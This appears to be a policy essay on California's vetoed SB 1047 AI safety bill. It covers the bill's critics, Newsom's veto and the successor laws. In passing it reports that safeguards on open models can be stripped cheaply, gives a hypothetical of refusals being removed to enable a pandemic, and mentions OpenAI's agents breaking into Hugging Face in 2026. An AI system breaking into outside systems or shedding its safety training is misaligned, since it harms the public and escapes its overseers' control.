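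The only cost estimate came from Alexander, a supporter of the bill, who wrote that safety testing "probably adds less than 1%" to the cost of a frontier model. He reasoned that training costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that most large developers already ran similar tests, but the figure was a guess. It did not include the annual audits that legislators added later.

Most start-ups would never have reached the $100 million threshold, which is the better answer to Lemley. The Assembly committee cited the threshold when it said the bill's requirements "are not onerous". But the bill changed again afterwards, with audits starting two years sooner, so the committee's assessment does not establish what the final version would have cost.

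#### Prison for mistakes

The most alarming objection was that developers could go to prison. Ball wrote in February that, under the perjury clause, a developer who turned out to be wrong "would be guilty of a felony". The start-up investor Y Combinator later promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse.

Brookings explained why this was mistaken. Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true, so an honest but wrong prediction does not qualify. Prosecutors also rarely bring perjury charges, because intent is hard to prove. Alexander, a doctor, said that he signs medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to jail if a diagnosis is wrong. Brookings did note a smaller worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, but the August amendments removed the clause.

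#### Harm done by users

Critics also objected to holding developers responsible for other people's crimes. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that the hacker MafiaBoy used a personal computer, and nobody would have prosecuted Microsoft. It argued that if a hacker fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker is to blame. Ball asked readers to imagine a 1984 law making computer manufacturers responsible for major harms committed with their machines.

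The comparison overstates developers' liability under the final bill. They had to take reasonable care, and the model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Aaronson offered a harder case in the comments on his post. A company learns that its model can help anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse, and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals, and a third uses the modified model to kill ten million people. Only the third is a murderer, but Aaronson thought the other two had done something like reckless endangerment. The computer analogy is convincing only if models will never make mass killing that much easier, and Ball conceded that AI might be "nothing like the computer".

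#### Open models

The most serious cost objection concerns the bill's effect on open models. Early critics said the shutdown requirement would ban open models, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The final text exempted those copies, although Brookings acknowledged that the wording remained ambiguous until August.

The duty of reasonable care was a bigger obstacle. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a developer planning to publish the weights of a dangerous model could hardly rely on safeguards. Nick Moran, a commenter on Aaronson's post, pointed out that the $10 million limit applied only to fine-tuning. The original developer also had to consider other modifications and combinations with outside software, however much someone spent on them. He concluded that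 the bill effectively outlawed releasing the weights of a covered model. That goes too far for a model with no dangerous abilities, and the bill excluded harms from combinations with other software if the model did not materially contribute to them. But a cautious legal department might well have blocked the release.

Supporters did not really deny this. Alexander expected companies would eventually be unable to release their most capable models openly, and thought this sounded good if those models could help build nuclear weapons. Aaronson called it "the intended effect". Ball valued open software for the innovation and competition it brings, and did not believe models had become dangerous enough to justify losing it. So the argument about open models, like the argument about timing, depends on how dangerous the models are.

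#### Leaving California

In his February post, Ball wrote "hello, Austin!" about the prospect of developers moving to Texas, though he was unsure whether the bill would apply only to Californian companies or to any model distributed in the state. As a reader of Hyperdimensional observed, moving would have achieved little in the second case. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* that start-ups had a better chance of great success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. Alexander offered to bet that no big AI company would leave, but the bill was vetoed, so the bet could not be settled.

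## The free-market opposition and Newsom's veto

Dean Ball belonged to a loose network of free-market think tanks and trade associations that campaigned against SB 1047 from the month Wiener introduced it. The groups disagreed about whether legislators could fix the bill and whether any government should regulate AI models at all.

### What each group did

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticized the bill in February 2024 in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. It thought the bill left developers with two bad options. They could certify a model's safety before training it, or accept a nine-step regime that included following all guidance from federal and state agencies, other standards bodies and industry practice. ITIF wanted the federal government to write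 safety standards, and did not object to such standards in general.

In April, Tyler Cowen, the economist who directs Mercatus, published Ball's objections on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Ball wrote that the bill's references to models breaking the law on their own, or escaping from data centres, were "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". The idea of models breaking the law on their own looks less like fiction since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

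The Foundation for American Innovation was the least hostile of the groups. In late May, a week after the Senate passed the bill, it wrote that safety testing and reporting for only the largest models and gravest risks would be "perfectly sensible". It praised the whistleblower protections, and its objections were to the details. For example, it accepted cybersecurity duties before a large training run but wanted developers to certify safety only before release. It also opposed a rule that would have made cloud providers publish uniform prices. Legislators later dropped the pricing rule, the certificate before training and the clause on models of similar performance, all of which the foundation had criticized.

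In June a coalition of think tanks and advocacy groups asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The signers of the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) included the Abundance Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. Adam Thierer, formerly of Mercatus, signed as a fellow of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. The signers pointed out that, because computing keeps getting cheaper, the bill would regulate a company that spent just over $100 million on a model but might exempt a rival that trained an equally large one for less six months later. Zvi Mowshowitz had noticed the same effect and complained that it made the bill too weak.

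R Street and NetChoice, a technology trade association, also attacked the bill, and both misdescribed its shutdown requirement. R Street's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* warned of a "kill switch" that a new state agency could use "in its sole discretion". NetChoice's *Flicking the Kill Switch on California’s AI Leadership* even suggested that competitors could shut down one another's work. Under the final text, only the developer would have had such a switch. NetChoice was more persuasive about existing law. It cited an AI-generated robocall imitating President Biden, which prosecutors handled under telecommunications and election law. But the robocall was a small harm that the law could punish afterwards, while SB 1047 was meant to prevent much larger ones.

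Alliance for the Future, a group led by Brian Chau, was the most combative. In his newsletter From the New World, Chau called the Center for AI Safety an "extremist organization" and argued that the bill would entrench large AI companies at the expense of start-ups. When the August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, he wrote that the division was gone "in name only". He had a point, since the Government Operations Agency took over its most important work.

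On 27 August, the day before the Assembly's final vote, R Street, NetChoice and TechFreedom joined five business and technology groups in asking Newsom for a veto. They acknowledged in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) that legislators had amended the bill in good faith, but said that it still regulated "model development instead of misuse". They also said that developers might struggle to establish the "average market price" of cloud computing, which the bill's $100 million test relied on, because large customers negotiate private discounts.

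In September, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the bill probably violated both the First Amendment, partly because of its shutdown requirement, and a federal law on stored communications. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court considered either claim.

Mercatus took part mainly through Ball, who also wrote against the bill in the Orange County Register. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* identifies him as a Mercatus fellow. Nobody signed the June or August letter on behalf of Mercatus. Ball opposed the bill to the end, but after the veto he suggested that parts of it were worth saving, which put him between the Foundation for American Innovation and Alliance for the Future. Mittelsteadt played no visible part in the campaign.

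### The case for leaving it to Washington

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Several free-market critics wanted Congress to do this for AI models.

They gave two main reasons. The first was that national security is the responsibility of the federal government, which has the relevant expertise. Rinehart wrote that if models really were as dangerous as some people claimed, California should not be the one regulating them. The second was the cost of complying with many different state laws. The day after the veto, R Street noted that SB 1047 would have applied to companies outside California and that states were considering almost 800 AI bills.

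Chau, Ball and a third author drafted a federal bill to pre-empt laws like SB 1047. As Chau described it in From the New World, courts would presume that a person who misused a model was responsible for the harm, unless that person could show the model had failed. States could still legislate on fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in fields such as medicine.

The draft would have helped developers more than victims of a catastrophe. A terrorist who used a model to build a weapon would have little reason to prove that the model had failed, and could rarely pay for the damage. The draft would also have left most of the patchwork of state rules in place, because most state AI bills in 2024 dealt with how AI is used.

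The bill's supporters replied that Congress had not acted and showed no sign of doing so. Wiener cited Congress's "continuing paralysis" on technology, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called federal legislation "a pipe dream". ITIF had said in February that Wiener was wrong to expect so little of Washington, and cited the new AI Safety Institute, but his forecast has held up better than ITIF's. R Street acknowledged that Congress had not formally authorised the institute, and developers worked with it voluntarily. Pre-emption in 2024 would therefore have removed a state law without putting binding federal safety rules in its place.

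### Opponents with other reasons

Many of the bill's opponents did not share the free-market view of regulation. Google, Meta and OpenAI had products at stake. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that OpenAI did make one free-market argument, that federal rules would avoid a patchwork of state laws. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ron Conway had money in AI companies, and many academics worried about losing access to open models.

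Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also opposed the bill out of concern for open software. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that Mozilla was "not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite".

The eight California Democrats in Congress who wrote to Newsom, led by Zoe Lofgren, thought safety testing was still too immature to support the bill. They also complained that the bill neglected misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes, which implies they wanted more regulation of those problems. The August coalition approvingly quoted only their letter's argument that developers cannot control what users do.

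People from these groups signed *Open Letter*, a September petition for a veto. Most of its 228 signatories were founders, engineers, investors or academics, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Chau and staff of the Abundance Institute also signed. No signatory listed Mercatus as an affiliation.

### What Newsom objected to

Newsom's reasons for the veto overlapped with the free-market case in places and contradicted it in others.

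Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated AI systems by size. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. R Street agreed that governments should regulate what AI does rather than how powerful it is.

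Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that, under this reasoning, rules for "high-stakes" uses could spread across the whole economy and burden every business that tried something new. He cited California's requirement that prospective state contractors document all their uses of generative AI. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that a rule for users would do little to stop a terrorist group from adapting an open model to build a weapon, because terrorists would not comply with it. His objection is strong for the harms that SB 1047 covered, but not for the ordinary risks that Newsom also had in mind.

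Newsom next argued that the bill could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This was nearly the opposite of the free-market position. ITIF and the Foundation for American Innovation had objected to early text that could have covered smaller models. Alexander thought nobody opposed the bill for being too lenient on them. Newsom's point has some merit, though, since DeepSeek's later models worried US government testers despite falling below the bill's computing threshold.

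Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on evidence. But he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. R Street quoted him as saying that AI policy must be "led by experts" and "rooted in science and fact", but in his veto message he used those words to describe research that state and federal agencies were already doing.

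Newsom and the free-market camp disagreed most sharply over California's role. Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. ITIF praised the veto but called this remark "misguided" and asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws before California tried again. Newsom did not mention open models, developers' liability for users' crimes or the First Amendment, three of the free-market camp's main concerns.

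### Who influenced him

The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that in mid-September Newsom stood backstage at a conference while two leaders in AI argued over whether he should sign SB 1047. Days before the veto, he said, without naming any callers, that his decision on such a divisive bill could depend on how persuasive his most recent caller had been.

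The bill's opponents had money and access. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, on this bill and dozens of other policies. Conway gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's 2021 campaign against a recall. White and Korte (2024) reported in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that opponents hired lobbying firms with ties to the governor, and that Nancy Pelosi, who is close to him, publicly opposed the bill. Transformer named one of the lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant working for Andreessen's firm.

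People Newsom knew wanted a veto, but these facts don't show that any of them persuaded him. He had also warned for years against over-regulating technology, and had vetoed a bill to restrict driverless trucks. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials without technical expertise may have seen a veto as the safer choice. The evidence that free-market think tanks influenced Newsom is even weaker. They sent him their arguments, but White and Korte's account covers companies, investors and members of Congress, and mentions no free-market think tank.

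### What came back

Newsom announced a working group alongside the veto and chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, as one of its leaders. Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, doubted that the group would achieve anything meaningful. It published its report in June 2025. Legislators wrote some of its recommendations into SB 53, a new bill by Wiener, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

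The table compares the two, using the account of SB 53 in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Financial threshold | $100 million in computing for the model | $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties |
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
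| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also revived the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It left out the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the checks on customers of large computing clusters. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

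For the laboratory in the earlier example, the highest penalty for a first violation fell from $15 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 allows fines when a company fails to publish its plan, while SB 1047 reserved its percentage penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The new law also lets developers follow comparable federal standards instead of filing twice, which partly addresses the complaint about duplication.

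Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had both signed the August 2024 letter, opposed SB 53 too. R Street was milder than before. Its *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* called most of the state's new AI laws "manageable", though it still preferred a federal approach. The column's most specific criticisms of SB 53, about trade secrets and compliance burdens, are in two opening paragraphs that the columnist had ChatGPT write.

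New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating lower penalties.

That same month President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This gave advocates of pre-emption part of what they wanted, but a president cannot override a state statute by order, and Congress still had not done so. Brookings called the order "punitive" and doubted whether it would deter the states.

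On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the first sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the second creates a state register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. Ball had thought SB 1047's provisions on audits, transparency and whistleblower protections worth considering separately. But SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year, while the provisions that Xinhua describes only regulate the auditors.

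The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed both laws with the familiar arguments that national and international standards were still developing and that California would add to the patchwork of rules. OpenAI, which had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, supported both laws. It also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would depend on what a model can do rather than on how much computing power was used to build it.
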